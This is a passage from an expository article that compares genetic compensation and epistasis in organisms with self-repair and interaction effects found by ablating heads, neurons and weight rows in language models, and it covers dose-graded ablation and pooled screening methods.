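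Rossi and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that the morpholino harmed embryos in some way unrelated to egfl7. If so, it should also harm mutants, which have almost no Egfl7 protein to lose. The researchers injected the offspring of parents that each carried one mutant copy, then genotyped 32 embryos with vessel defects. If the injection harmed all embryos equally, about 8 should have had two mutant copies, but only 3 did. At half a nanogram, the count was 1 of 42. At 2 or 4 nanograms, however, the morpholino activated p53, a stress-response gene whose activation is often a sign of off-target damage, so the experiment was informative only at the lower doses.

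To find out what protected the mutants, Rossi and colleagues compared the levels of more than 6,000 proteins in mutant and normal embryos. Only one, Emilin3a, differed significantly. It shares an important part of its structure with Egfl7 and was more than five times as abundant in the mutants. Its level did not rise in embryos injected with the morpholino. Injecting emilin RNA together with the morpholino protected a significant proportion of embryos from the circulatory defects. This is the best evidence that the emilins replace Egfl7, because a related gene can become more active without helping. *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation by exon-junction complex proteins Y14/RNP-4 and MAGOH/MAG-1* notes that mutants lacking another blood vessel gene, vegfaa, raise the expression of its duplicate and still have underdeveloped vessels.

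Some of the same researchers then looked for the trigger, studying several genes in zebrafish and mouse cells (El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2019, *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*). When they supplied mutants with working RNA from the lost gene, the related genes stayed active, so the missing protein could not be the trigger. Many mutations introduce an early stop signal into a gene's RNA, and cells destroy such RNA. When they disabled a protein needed for this destruction, the compensation disappeared. They also injected normal embryos with RNA designed to decay quickly, and related genes became more active by six hours after fertilisation, but RNA that resisted decay had no such effect. They named this response transcriptional adaptation.

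This explains why a knockdown could do more harm than a mutation, and it also predicts that two knockouts of the same gene can have different effects. El-Brolosy and colleagues deleted the whole egfl7 gene, so the fish made no faulty RNA to destroy. These fish had pronounced vessel defects and a smaller rise in emilin expression than the original mutants. *Transcriptional adaptation in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports a similar pattern for the worm gene unc-89. Worms with an early stop signal in the gene look normal, whereas worms with a large deletion that removes part of its promoter grow poorly and have fertility defects.

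Compensation does not explain every mismatch. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* attributes many to toxic or off-target effects of morpholinos, and adds that older fish sometimes compensate where younger ones do not. Researchers therefore have to test for compensation gene by gene, as Rossi and colleagues did.

### Self-repair in language models

The backup name movers were the first well-known case of compensation in a language model, but they came from one small model and one kind of sentence. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. They also measured its total effect, by replacing its output with its output on other prompts and recording how far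 the logit fell. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large, since ablating a layer can also damage whatever later layers compute from it.

Some later layers offset the loss. For example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones. They also found that late MLP layers normally lowered the score of the top answer, but lowered it less when an earlier attention layer was missing. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training and would have been a natural explanation for the backups.

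Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They defined the quantity as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Ablating the head removes that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The difference of 0.3 is the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in later layers, across several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain it.

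"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" identifies two contributors to this compensation. One is the normalisation step before the output, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else in it larger, including other components' support for the correct token. The paper estimates that this restores about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though the figure is rough because extreme values had to be capped. How often the stream shrinks depends on the type of ablation. For one head in the model Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation shrank the stream every time and resample ablation did so about 91 per cent of the time.

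The other contributor to self-repair is what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose an early head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The neuron has stopped counteracting the head rather than taken over its function. They found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but different neurons did so on different prompts. For one head, no neuron in the last layer was among the ten strongest contributors to self-repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

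Neither mechanism explains why a model would have backups. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that each layer corrects whatever error remains in the provisional answer held in the residual stream. If an early head has already copied the right name, later heads capable of copying have nothing to correct, but if that head is missing, one of them copies the name instead. They found support for this idea in the backup name movers, which copy names in some ordinary text and also start copying when they receive the input that the primary name movers normally read. An informal observation counts against the idea, since the model did not seem to compensate for the loss of previous token heads or induction heads.

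### Ablation as a dose

All these studies removed a component and looked at what changed. A single deletion is not enough to tell whether a backup switched on after the loss or a component was responding in proportion all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried to tell these apart by changing a component's signal in steps.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models, each with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's tokens. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of this margin.

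Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on a statement x, and a(x′) its activation on the partner statement. Their midpoint is m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and their contrast is Δ = a(x′) − a(x). The experimenter then sets the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ,

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation. At λ = 0 it has the midpoint value, which favours neither answer, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's activation, so its signal is reversed.

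Any replacement value v corresponds to some dose, λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. The head from the previous section outputs 7 for the past tense and 5 for the present, so its midpoint is 6. Mean ablation sets the output to 6, a dose of 0. Resample ablation gives a dose of 1 or −1, depending on the tense of the replacement sentence. Zero ablation gives a dose of −6 in a past-tense sentence, which is six times the reversed signal, and +6 in a present-tense one, which is six times the normal signal. It therefore exaggerates the information the experimenter meant to delete. Real components have a different midpoint and contrast for each pair of inputs, so even mean ablation gives different doses on different prompts.

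### Counterweights

With the core held at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contributions of other components. They replaced a component's activation with its activation on the partner statement, where they held the core at the same dose, and recorded how far the verdict margin fell. A positive contribution means that the component supports the right answer. Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

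E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is a component's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope γ measures how strongly that contribution depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call the component a counterweight if its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens (γ < 0) and a relay if its contribution falls (γ > 0).

Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of the Mistral model is a counterweight with own ≈ −0.39 and γ ≈ −0.40. The line gives these contributions:

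- Core intact (λ = 1): −0.39 − 0.40 = −0.79
- Core at half strength (λ = 0.5): −0.39 − 0.20 = −0.59
- Core neutral (λ = 0): −0.39
- Core reversed (λ = −1): −0.39 + 0.40 = +0.01

The neuron's measured contribution was −0.77 on true statements and −0.75 on false ones with the core intact, and +0.02 and +0.05 with the core reversed. Neutralising the core raises the contribution by 0.40, but the neuron still pushes against the right answer, only less strongly than before. Someone who tried only that intervention might conclude that the neuron was compensating.

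Ahmad and colleagues studied 81 directions that the core could influence. Each direction is a neuron or a finer part of an attention head or MLP layer, and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in varying amounts. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the cutoff.

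They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained 91 per cent of the variance in those contributions for Llama, 90 per cent for Qwen, 80 per cent for Gemma and 65 per cent for Mistral.

The models' weights alone also partly predicted the size of the slopes. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the vector the core writes to the residual stream matches the vectors each direction reads from it. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope was 0.73 overall and ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 within individual models. However, the alignment does not predict the slope's sign, and it correlates about as well with a direction's contribution in the intact model. It may therefore partly identify directions that matter to the verdict for any reason.

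### How far the law reaches

The held-out doses lie between the doses used for fitting, so predicting them shows that the response is smooth but not that it is linear. Adding a quadratic term made the fit to the held-out points about six times better by the study's error measure but barely changed the slopes. The linear fit fails outside the range from 1 to −1. For the Mistral neuron at λ = −7, it predicts a contribution of 2.41, but the measured values were 1.44 and 1.73.

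The study also covers only one task and reads the answer at a single token. It takes its directions from a list of those that most promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "fake", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about the models as a whole. The lines describe averages over roughly 480 to 600 pairs of statements, so they could look smooth even if a component switched on abruptly at a different dose for each statement. The variation that Rushing and Nanda found between individual tokens therefore remains largely unexplained.

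A negative slope does not always mean opposition. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of the Mistral model has a negative slope (γ = −0.093), but it contributes almost nothing while the core is intact (0.002) and supports the right answer once the core is neutral (own = 0.095). It looks much more like a backup, even though its response is also gradual. Ahmad and colleagues describe self-repair as the release of an existing opposition, which fits neuron 8773 well but fits neuron 4907 only if "opposition" is used loosely.

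The law did hold on another task, indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Ahmad and colleagues used two of the primary name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, as the core. Of the ten heads from the published circuit that lie in later layers, where the intervention can reach them, seven followed the law. All seven had negative slopes, and five were backup name movers. The negative name mover 10.7, which earlier research had found to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict, had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 as well. Apparently, 11.10 had been responding to the core largely through 10.7.

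### Change in the cell and opposition in the network

Cells and networks can both compensate for the loss of a part. A zebrafish embryo with a faulty egfl7 gene destroys the faulty RNA, transcribes related genes more actively and accumulates their proteins over hours. It ends up with more than five times as much of one protein as a normal embryo. A trained network has no comparable process during an ablation. Its weights stay fixed and its later layers apply the same calculations to an altered input, so any compensation must already be implicit in the weights. On the two tasks in the dose study, much of the compensation is a gradual response already operating in the intact model.

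An ablation is therefore more like a sudden knockdown than a mutation that an animal has had since fertilisation. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which temporarily silencing a brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupted their singing. Permanently destroying the region also impaired singing, but the birds recovered. They attribute the immediate disruption to effects on other circuits that depended on the region. A sudden intervention can thus exaggerate a part's importance, while a permanent one can hide it.

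Cells can also contain opposing effects that exist before any gene is deleted. If a transcription factor activates both a gene and a repressor of that gene, deleting the factor removes both the activation and the repression, and the gene's expression may hardly change. To distinguish this from transcriptional adaptation, a biologist can check whether related genes become more active over time after the deletion.

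In both systems, some of the compensation depends on how the experimenter removes the part. Fish that make faulty egfl7 RNA compensate more than fish that make no egfl7 RNA, although neither has a working protein. Zero ablation shrinks the residual stream more reliably than resample ablation does, and normalisation then amplifies what is left. Ahmad and colleagues checked three counterweights and found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the change in contribution. But their intervention swaps a signal for its opposite, which does not necessarily shrink the stream, so this result does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary ablations.

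### Using graded doses

Pharmacologists usually test a drug at several concentrations, because the same drug may do nothing at a low dose, act on its target at a moderate dose and poison the cell at a high one. For morpholinos, Rossi and colleagues advised keeping the dose too low to activate p53 and adjusting it until it causes no further defects in mutants that already lack the gene. The corresponding precaution for a language model is to keep a component's activation within the range it takes on real inputs.

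Testing several doses within that range can also separate explanations that a deletion cannot. Suppose neutralising a head raises a later component's contribution from 0 to 0.4. When half the signal remains, the contribution should be about 0.2 if the response is proportional, but still 0 if the component switches on only when the signal is gone. Reporting the contribution in the intact model as well would show whether the component stops opposing the answer or starts supporting it.

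Interpretability researchers have a clear advantage over biologists because they can set an activation exactly. Biologists have to measure how much of a gene's product remains, and the cell may already have made up part of the loss, as in the Nipbl mice. But interpretability researchers still have to choose a sensible scale. Multiplying a component's output by a number below one can reverse a signal it was meant to weaken, even though it seems equivalent to a knockdown. The tense head has a midpoint of 6, so halving an output of 7 to 3.5 gives a dose of −2.5, which more than reverses the past-tense signal. Halving the distance from the midpoint gives 6.5, which leaves half the signal in place. This requires a suitable midpoint, which matched pairs of inputs supply for true and false statements. Open-ended text often has no matching input, so researchers have to justify a different neutral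 value before calling any dose partial.

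## Removing two parts at once

Removing one part at a time can miss a part that has a backup, so geneticists also delete genes in pairs. They have developed ways to measure what the second deletion adds and to infer how the two genes are arranged.

### Measuring an interaction

Let D(A) be the damage from removing part A, such as a fall in growth or logit difference, or a rise in loss. The genetic interaction, or epistasis, between A and B is

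I = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B).

If the harm from removing both parts equals the sum of the harms from removing each alone, I is zero. A positive value means that removing both does more harm than that sum. The extreme case is synthetic lethality, in which a cell survives losing either part but dies if it loses both. A negative value means less harm than the sum, as in suppression, where removing the second part cancels harm done by removing the first. Geneticists usually measure growth instead of harm, so their signs are reversed, and a "negative interaction" in their papers corresponds to a positive I here.

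For growth rates, they usually multiply the separate effects instead of adding them. If one deletion leaves 80 per cent of normal growth and another leaves 50 per cent, two independent deletions should leave 40 per cent. With W as growth relative to the normal strain, the interaction becomes

I = W(A) × W(B) − W(A and B).

Taking logarithms turns the multiplicative rule back into an additive one (Phenix, Morin and colleagues, 2011, *Quantitative Epistasis Analysis and Pathway Inference from Genetic Interaction Data*).

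Whether two mutations count as interacting can depend on the choice of rule. In the example, the additive rule predicts growth of 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the multiplicative rule predicts 0.4. If the double mutant grows at 0.4, it shows no interaction by the multiplicative rule but grows better than the additive rule predicts. If it grows at 0.3, it shows no interaction by the additive rule but a harmful one by the multiplicative rule.

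In language models, an interaction can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a model prefers "Bob" to "Alice" by 3 logits, and removing either of two heads lowers that preference by 1 logit while removing both lowers it by 2. There is no interaction in logits. But the probability of "Bob", considering only the two names, falls from 0.953 to 0.881 after one removal and to 0.731 after both. The two separate drops of 0.072 add up to 0.144, but the actual drop is 0.222, so a researcher who measured probability would report an interaction of 0.078. Logit differences are logarithms of odds, and cross-entropy losses are negative logarithms of probabilities, so adding effects on those scales corresponds to the geneticists' multiplicative rule.

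Interactions also depend on where in the system the researcher measures them. *Emergence and propagation of epistasis in metabolic networks* (Kryazhimskiy, 2021) showed mathematically that a weak interaction inside one part of a cell's metabolism can be distorted by the time it affects growth. An interaction measured in growth is therefore uncertain evidence about how two enzymes affect each other's reactions.

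### AND and OR arrangements

Two simple arrangements produce interactions of opposite sign. In an OR arrangement, the output appears if either part works, as with duplicate genes. In an AND arrangement, it appears only if both work, as with two proteins that are useless except as halves of one machine. If the output is 1 when present and 0 when absent, the experiments give these results:

| Experiment | AND | OR |
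|---|---|---|
| Remove one part from the intact system | Output lost | Output unchanged |
| Remove both parts | Output lost | Output lost |
| Restore one part after removing both | Output still missing | Output returns |
| Interaction, I | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 |

Removing parts one at a time therefore finds AND pairs and misses OR pairs, and restoring them one at a time does the reverse. Similarly, patching altered activations into a normal run misses OR pairs, while patching normal activations into an altered run misses AND pairs. This helps explain why the two procedures ranked GPT-2 Small's heads so differently.

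*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) examined an AND arrangement in a small transformer compiled from a known program. The transformer detects whether an A comes immediately before a B. A statistical model that added the effects of "the previous token is A" and "the current token is B" explained about half the variance in the transformer's detector, and one that also included the product of the two explained all of it. The interaction depends on the choice of basis, because it disappears if the researcher treats the finished detector as a single component.

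Real parts seldom fit either pattern exactly. A backup may take over only some of what the removed part did, and two parts can interact for reasons other than AND or OR. The sign of an interaction is therefore a clue to how the parts are arranged, but the yeast data show that it is easy to misread.

### The yeast double-mutant map

The largest set of double deletions comes from baker's yeast. In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016), Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues used automated crosses to combine mutations in pairs and measured how well the resulting strains grew. They could not delete essential genes, so for 868 of them they used versions that work less well as the temperature rises, and grew the cells at a temperature where these versions still partly worked.

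Researchers made about 23 million yeast double mutants, covering some 90 per cent of yeast genes. They found about 550,000 harmful interactions and 350,000 beneficial ones, in which the double mutant grew better than expected. Interactions are still rare. The average gene had a harmful interaction with about 2 per cent of the genes tested against it and a beneficial one with about 1 per cent. Essential genes had roughly five times as many interactions as nonessential ones.

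About 10,000 pairs of nonessential genes were synthetically lethal. Only about 1,000 yeast genes are essential on their own in standard conditions, but another 3,300 or so become essential once the cell has lost some other gene. A screen of single deletions would class those 3,300 as dispensable.

The sign of the interaction between proteins in the same complex depends on the kind of mutation. Of 97 complexes made mostly of nonessential proteins, 20 had mainly beneficial interactions between their members and five had mainly harmful ones. The beneficial interactions fit the AND pattern, because deleting one member already disables the complex and deleting another adds little. But most complexes made of essential proteins had mainly harmful interactions. The mutations in these complexes only weakened each protein, so a second mutation could weaken the complex further. The physical arrangement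 is similar in both cases, so the opposite signs probably come at least partly from the dose.

Many beneficial interactions had little to do with shared function. About three-quarters were between genes that seemed to work in different compartments of the cell. Some involved the proteasome, which destroys unwanted proteins. A mutation can make an essential protein so unstable that the proteasome destroys too much of it. A second mutation that weakens the proteasome leaves more of the protein intact. Costanzo and colleagues estimated that this kind of suppression explained about 30 per cent of the proteasome's beneficial interactions. Other mutations slow cell division, which can hide a second defect that would otherwise have limited growth.

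A single interaction is thus weak evidence about what a gene does, but researchers can learn much more from the gene's whole pattern of interactions. For example, the essential gene *IPA1* had no known function when Costanzo and colleagues noticed that its pattern resembled those of genes that help finish the ends of RNA copies. They then showed that cells with a faulty *IPA1* process RNA ends badly.

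The map describes one genetic background under one set of conditions, and about 1,000 of the 5,400 genes tested had few interactions there. Gene interactions also depend on context in human cells. In *Systematic interrogations of biological functions*, Fong describes about 6 million combined gene disruptions in breast, lung and throat tumour cells. They revealed about 1,800 combinations that the cells could not tolerate, and only 34 per cent of these applied across tumour types. Such combinations interest cancer researchers because a tumour that has lost one gene of a synthetically lethal pair may die from a drug that blocks the other, while healthy cells survive.

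### Name movers, backups and negative heads

An experiment on GPT-2 Small's name mover heads closely parallels a double deletion. Erramilli ablated the primary, backup and negative name movers as groups, separately and together, and measured the logit difference on the indirect object task.

On one prompt template, removing the primary heads cost 0.463 logits and removing the backups cost 0.350. Adding these predicts a joint loss of 0.813, but removing both groups cost 1.869. The interaction is

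I = 1.869 − 0.463 − 0.350 ≈ 1.06.

Removing the backups therefore causes a drop of 0.350 when the primary heads are working and 1.406 when they have been removed. The two groups behave partly like an OR pair, but neither fully replaces the other, since removing either one alone does some harm.

Removing the negative name movers, which suppress names, helps the model on this task. Erramilli measured their effects with mean ablation on eight kinds of prompt, which combined four sentence frames with two orders of the names:

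| Heads removed | Average damage, in logits |
|---|---|
| Primary name movers | 0.304 |
| Negative name movers | −2.270 |
| Both, if the effects added up | −1.966 |
| Both, as measured | −0.136 |

The interaction is −0.136 − (−1.966) = 1.830. Erramilli's explanation is that the negative heads strongly suppress "Bob" while the primary heads are writing it, so removing the negative heads gives a large boost. Without the primary heads there is much less to suppress, so removing the negative heads helps by only 0.440.

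By the same figures, removing the primary heads causes a drop of 0.304 logits in the intact model but 2.134 once the negative heads are gone. The single ablation did not show most of the primary heads' contribution because the negative heads suppressed less at the same time. This agrees with the dose experiments of Ahmad and colleagues, in which the negative head 10.7 responded to the name movers more steeply than any other head.

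The interaction between primary and negative heads was also larger than the one between primary and backup heads, which averaged about 1.08 on the same prompts. It was larger for all eight kinds of prompt and under zero ablation. Both interactions are positive, but negative heads do not substitute for name movers, so it would be wrong to interpret the larger interaction as redundancy.

Erramilli also tested whether interactions improve predictions for held-out interventions, using 239 combinations of ablated heads on one template. A model with a separate effect for each group and no interactions explained 75 per cent of the variance. Adding the primary–backup interaction raised this to 77 per cent, while adding the primary–negative interaction instead raised it to 89 per cent. A model with all three pairwise interactions explained 91 per cent. Pairwise interactions did not fully account for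 the effect of removing all three groups, which differed from the effect predicted from single and paired removals by 0.319 logits under mean ablation and 0.601 under zero ablation.

### Pairs of weight rows

*Structure is not mechanism* reports a more extreme case in DNABERT-2, a model trained to fill in hidden pieces of DNA sequences. Removing one row of weights from an MLP layer raised the loss by 0.0218, and removing another row from the same layer raised it by 0.0064. Removing both raised it by 2.0400, an interaction of 2.0118. Each single removal cut the typical probability of the correct piece by about 2 per cent or less, while the double removal cut it by a factor of more than seven.

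The pair also stood out in a separate analysis. The experimenters measured the loss after removing combinations drawn from ten rows, then fitted two models to the results, one with a term for each row and one that also had a term for each of the 45 pairs. Adding the pair terms raised the share of variance explained on 20 held-out combinations from 58 to 79 per cent. The largest pair term was the one for these two rows, although the fitting data did not include the experiment that removed only those two.

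The interaction depended heavily on the dose. When the experimenters halved both rows instead of removing them, it was only 0.0528. If the interaction were proportional to the product of the two doses, it would have fallen to a quarter of its full size, about 0.50, but it fell to less than a thirtieth. The model evidently performs well with half of each row but badly when both are removed. A researcher who only partially suppressed the rows would greatly underestimate how much the model depends on the pair.

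The same study found a case of suppression in SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model. It removed three rows of the MLP in layer 7, singly and in pairs:

| Rows removed | Rise in loss | Prediction from adding |
|---|---|---|
| 227 | 698.9% | |
| 161 | 287.2% | |
| 749 | 2.2% | |
| 227 and 161 | 866.6% | 986.1% |
| 227 and 749 | 772.9% | 701.1% |
| 161 and 749 | 2.1% | 289.4% |

Removing row 161 nearly quadruples the loss, but if row 749 is removed too, the model works almost normally. A mistake in restoring the weights between experiments could produce the same pattern, so the experimenters repeated all six measurements with independently written code and checked the intact model after every restoration. They got the same values, and the order in which they removed the rows made no difference.

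This interaction remains on any scale that preserves the order of results from better to worse, because removing row 749 slightly harms the intact model but greatly helps the model that lacks row 161. In DNABERT-2, both removals are harmful whether or not the other row is present, so some unusual scale could in principle make their effects additive.

Removing a second row could not restore information that only row 161 supplied, so nearly all the damage from removing row 161 alone must arise because later layers receive row 749's contribution without row 161's. Li and Janson call this kind of ablation damage spoofing, as distinct from deletion. Similarly, losing an enzyme can harm a cell by letting a poisonous intermediate build up, and deleting the enzyme that makes the intermediate then prevents the buildup.

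*Structure is not mechanism* proposes no mechanism for the pair, but its weight measurements are evidence against the simple idea that the two rows do opposite things and so cancel out. The two rows' weights point in more similar directions than those of any other pair among the layer's 200 largest rows.

### Putting genes in order

Geneticists also use double mutants to work out which gene acts first. In 1992 Avery and Wasserman set out rules for doing so in a pathway that responds to a signal. The rules apply when a double mutant looks like one of the two single mutants. The deletion whose effect remains visible is said to mask the other. Phenix and colleagues state the rules for gene deletions as follows:

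- Each deletion must affect the trait either when the signal is on or when it is off, but not in both states.
- If the deletions have their effects in opposite signal states, the masked gene is upstream and represses the other gene.
- If the deletions have their effects in the same signal state, the masked gene is downstream and the other gene activates it.

Sex determination in the worm *C. elegans* illustrates the rule for opposite states. Worms with two X chromosomes normally become hermaphrodites, and worms with one become males. Deleting the gene *her-1* turns worms with one X into hermaphrodites, while deleting *tra-1* turns worms with two into males. Worms that lack both genes are male whatever their chromosomes, so the loss of *tra-1* masks the loss of *her-1*. The rule therefore places *her-1* upstream as a repressor of *tra-1*, which makes sense because *her-1* has no effect if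 the gene it represses is missing.

Cell death in the same worm illustrates the rule for a shared state. Certain cells need the gene *ced-3* to die, and neighbouring cells need *ced-1* to engulf the corpses. Corpses accumulate when only *ced-1* is missing, but the cells survive when *ced-3* is missing, whether or not *ced-1* is present. Here the loss of *ced-3* masks the loss of *ced-1*, which acts downstream. The gene whose deletion masks the other can therefore be either upstream or downstream, and a researcher who picks the wrong rule will reverse the order.

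The rules rest on the strong assumptions that the signal and both genes are either fully on or fully off, and that the genes have no other effects on the trait. Phenix and colleagues found further conditions when they put the rules into a mathematical model. The rule for opposite states works only if the upstream gene acts solely through the downstream one, while the rule for a shared state works only if the upstream gene also affects the trait by some other route. Without that other route, the two single mutants would look the same and neither deletion could mask the other.

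A double mutant can also suggest the wrong order for two genes if a deletion leaves some activity behind, or if the genes act at different stages of development. For example, *egl-18* acts earlier than *lin-15*, by helping to produce the cells from which a vulva can form. Worms without *egl-18* have no vulva, and worms without *lin-15* have too many. Double mutants have none, which might wrongly suggest that *egl-18* acts downstream of *lin-15*.

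Phenix and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions by measuring each deletion's effect with the signal on and with it off, then subtracting one from the other. The subtraction removes any effect that does not depend on the signal, and under their model the masked gene is then always downstream. They tested the method on the genes that yeast uses to digest galactose, measuring growth and gene expression. It recovered about 80 per cent of the known relationships, with no false positives.

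### When masking does not reveal an order

In a transformer the order of the layers is known, so it can be used to check the rules. The rules work fairly well for the name movers. Removing the primary heads takes away most of the effect of removing the negative heads on the same prompts. By the rule for a shared state, the negative heads should be downstream of the primary heads, which should activate them. This matches the published circuit, although some of the effect remains and one primary head is in the same layer as one of the negative heads.

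The rules fail for the rows in SmolLM2. *Structure is not mechanism* does not apply them to this pair, so this is an inference from its measurements and from how a transformer works. Removing row 749 masks the effect of removing row 161, and both removals raise the loss on the same text, so the rule for a shared state would place row 161 downstream of row 749. But both rows belong to layer 7, which computes all its outputs at once from the same input. Neither row's output can affect the other's during a run on fixed text, so neither order is possible.

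The interaction must arise in later layers, which receive both contributions. A geneticist with the same figures but no wiring diagram would have good reason to suspect a hierarchy. *Sign epistasis caused by hierarchy within signalling cascades* describes a model of two bacterial repressors in which one mutation can reverse the effect of another, much as removing row 161 reverses the effect of removing row 749. Swapping the repressors' positions in the model also swapped which one showed the reversal, so their order was responsible. In SmolLM2, two parts working side by side produce a similar reversal.

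Masking in a model is therefore evidence that two components affect some shared later step, but only weak evidence that one acts on the other. To test more directly whether one acts on the other, researchers can remove the earlier component and check whether the later one's output changes.

### All combinations of ten heads

The effect of removing a pair of parts can depend on which other parts are missing. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) examined this in GPT-2 Small in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*. They chose ten heads from the indirect object circuit and measured the logit difference for all 1,024 combinations of intact and ablated heads. The ten included the three primary name movers but no backup or negative name movers, which stayed active throughout.

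For any two of the ten heads, the other eight can be in 256 states, and the interaction may differ in each. Aghilar and colleagues record two numbers for each pair, redundancy and synergy. Redundancy is the largest amount, across those states, by which the damage from removing both heads exceeds the sum of the damages from removing each alone. An OR arrangement produces redundancy. Synergy is the largest amount by which the joint damage falls short of that sum, as in an AND arrangement. Their formula has the opposite sign to the damage-based interaction because it measures what restoring the heads adds.

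| Heads | Relation in the published circuit | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token and induction | One feeds the other | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | One feeds the other | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate token and S-inhibition | One feeds the other | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate token and induction | Separate routes for the same information | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two primary name movers | Same role | 0.272 | 0.165 |
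| Two S-inhibition heads | Same role | 0.200 | 0.039 |

The first four rows fit the circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped. Heads that form a chain depend on each other and show synergy, while the duplicate token and induction heads can substitute for each other and show redundancy. Heads with the same role are less predictable and not always interchangeable. The S-inhibition heads, for example, show more synergy than redundancy.

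Some pairs of name mover heads are redundant in one state of the circuit and synergistic in another. In a single signed score, these effects would offset each other, and the score might be near zero, as if the heads did not interact. It can therefore be better to score the two effects separately.

The experiment also shows that restoring heads one at a time can hide their contribution. With the other nine heads ablated, restoring name mover 9.9 changed the logit difference by −0.052, and restoring 10.0 changed it by −0.235, so neither head appears to help. In the most favourable combination of the other heads, however, they added 0.534 and 0.783. This is expected from the circuit, in which the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads.

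Synergy and redundancy reflect only the most extreme of 256 states, which may be far from any state the model is normally in. They show that an interaction can occur, but not how often it matters. An average over states would be a better measure of this, but it would hide the changes of sign that Aghilar and colleagues wanted to expose.

Even a complete list of pairwise interactions can miss how a system works. Aghilar and colleagues give the example of an output that is 1 when an odd number of three inputs are on. If one input is random, knowing the other two doesn't help predict the output. Several standard measures of pairwise interaction therefore give zero for every pair, although all three inputs affect the output.

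Biologists have measured such higher-order interactions in single proteins. *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein* covers all 8,192 combinations of changes at 13 positions and defines a three-way interaction as the amount by which a third change alters the interaction between the other two. The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have about 67 million.

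## Screens that perturb many parts at once

The number of possible experiments grows much faster than the number of parts. The roughly 6,000 genes of baker's yeast form about 18 million pairs and 36 billion triples. The 1,024 attention heads of the language model Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. Geneticists have made double mutants for most of the yeast pairs, but they automated the crosses and measured only growth. Recording the expression of every gene in each mutant would cost far more.

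Ablations are faster. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that ablating a set of heads in this model and testing it on 120 questions takes about 1.7 seconds on one processor. At that speed, testing every head separately would take half an hour, every pair ten days, and every triple almost ten years.

In a pooled screen, researchers perturb many parts in each experiment and work out their separate effects afterwards. This can save a lot of work when only a few parts matter. The mathematics behind it is called compressed sensing.

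### How a few combinations can reveal many effects

The basic equation is

y = Ax + w.

Here x is a list of the n unknown effects. Each row of the table A describes one experiment, with a 1 for every part removed and a 0 for every part left alone. The list y holds the results, and w is the difference between each result and the sum of the separate effects. If an experiment removes only heads 2 and 5, its result is x₂ + x₅ + w, and that result alone doesn't determine either effect.

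An ordinary screen removes one part per experiment, so it needs n experiments to test n parts. With fewer experiments than unknown effects, infinitely many sets of effects fit the results, so the experimenter needs a further assumption. Compressed sensing assumes sparsity, meaning that most effects are zero or close to it.

Suppose a model has seven heads and a researcher runs three experiments:

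| Experiment | Heads removed | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 3 |

If only one head matters, it must be head 3, because no other head is in experiments 2 and 3 but not in experiment 1. Each head is in a different set of experiments, so three experiments are enough to find the one that matters among seven heads, and ten would be enough for 1,023.

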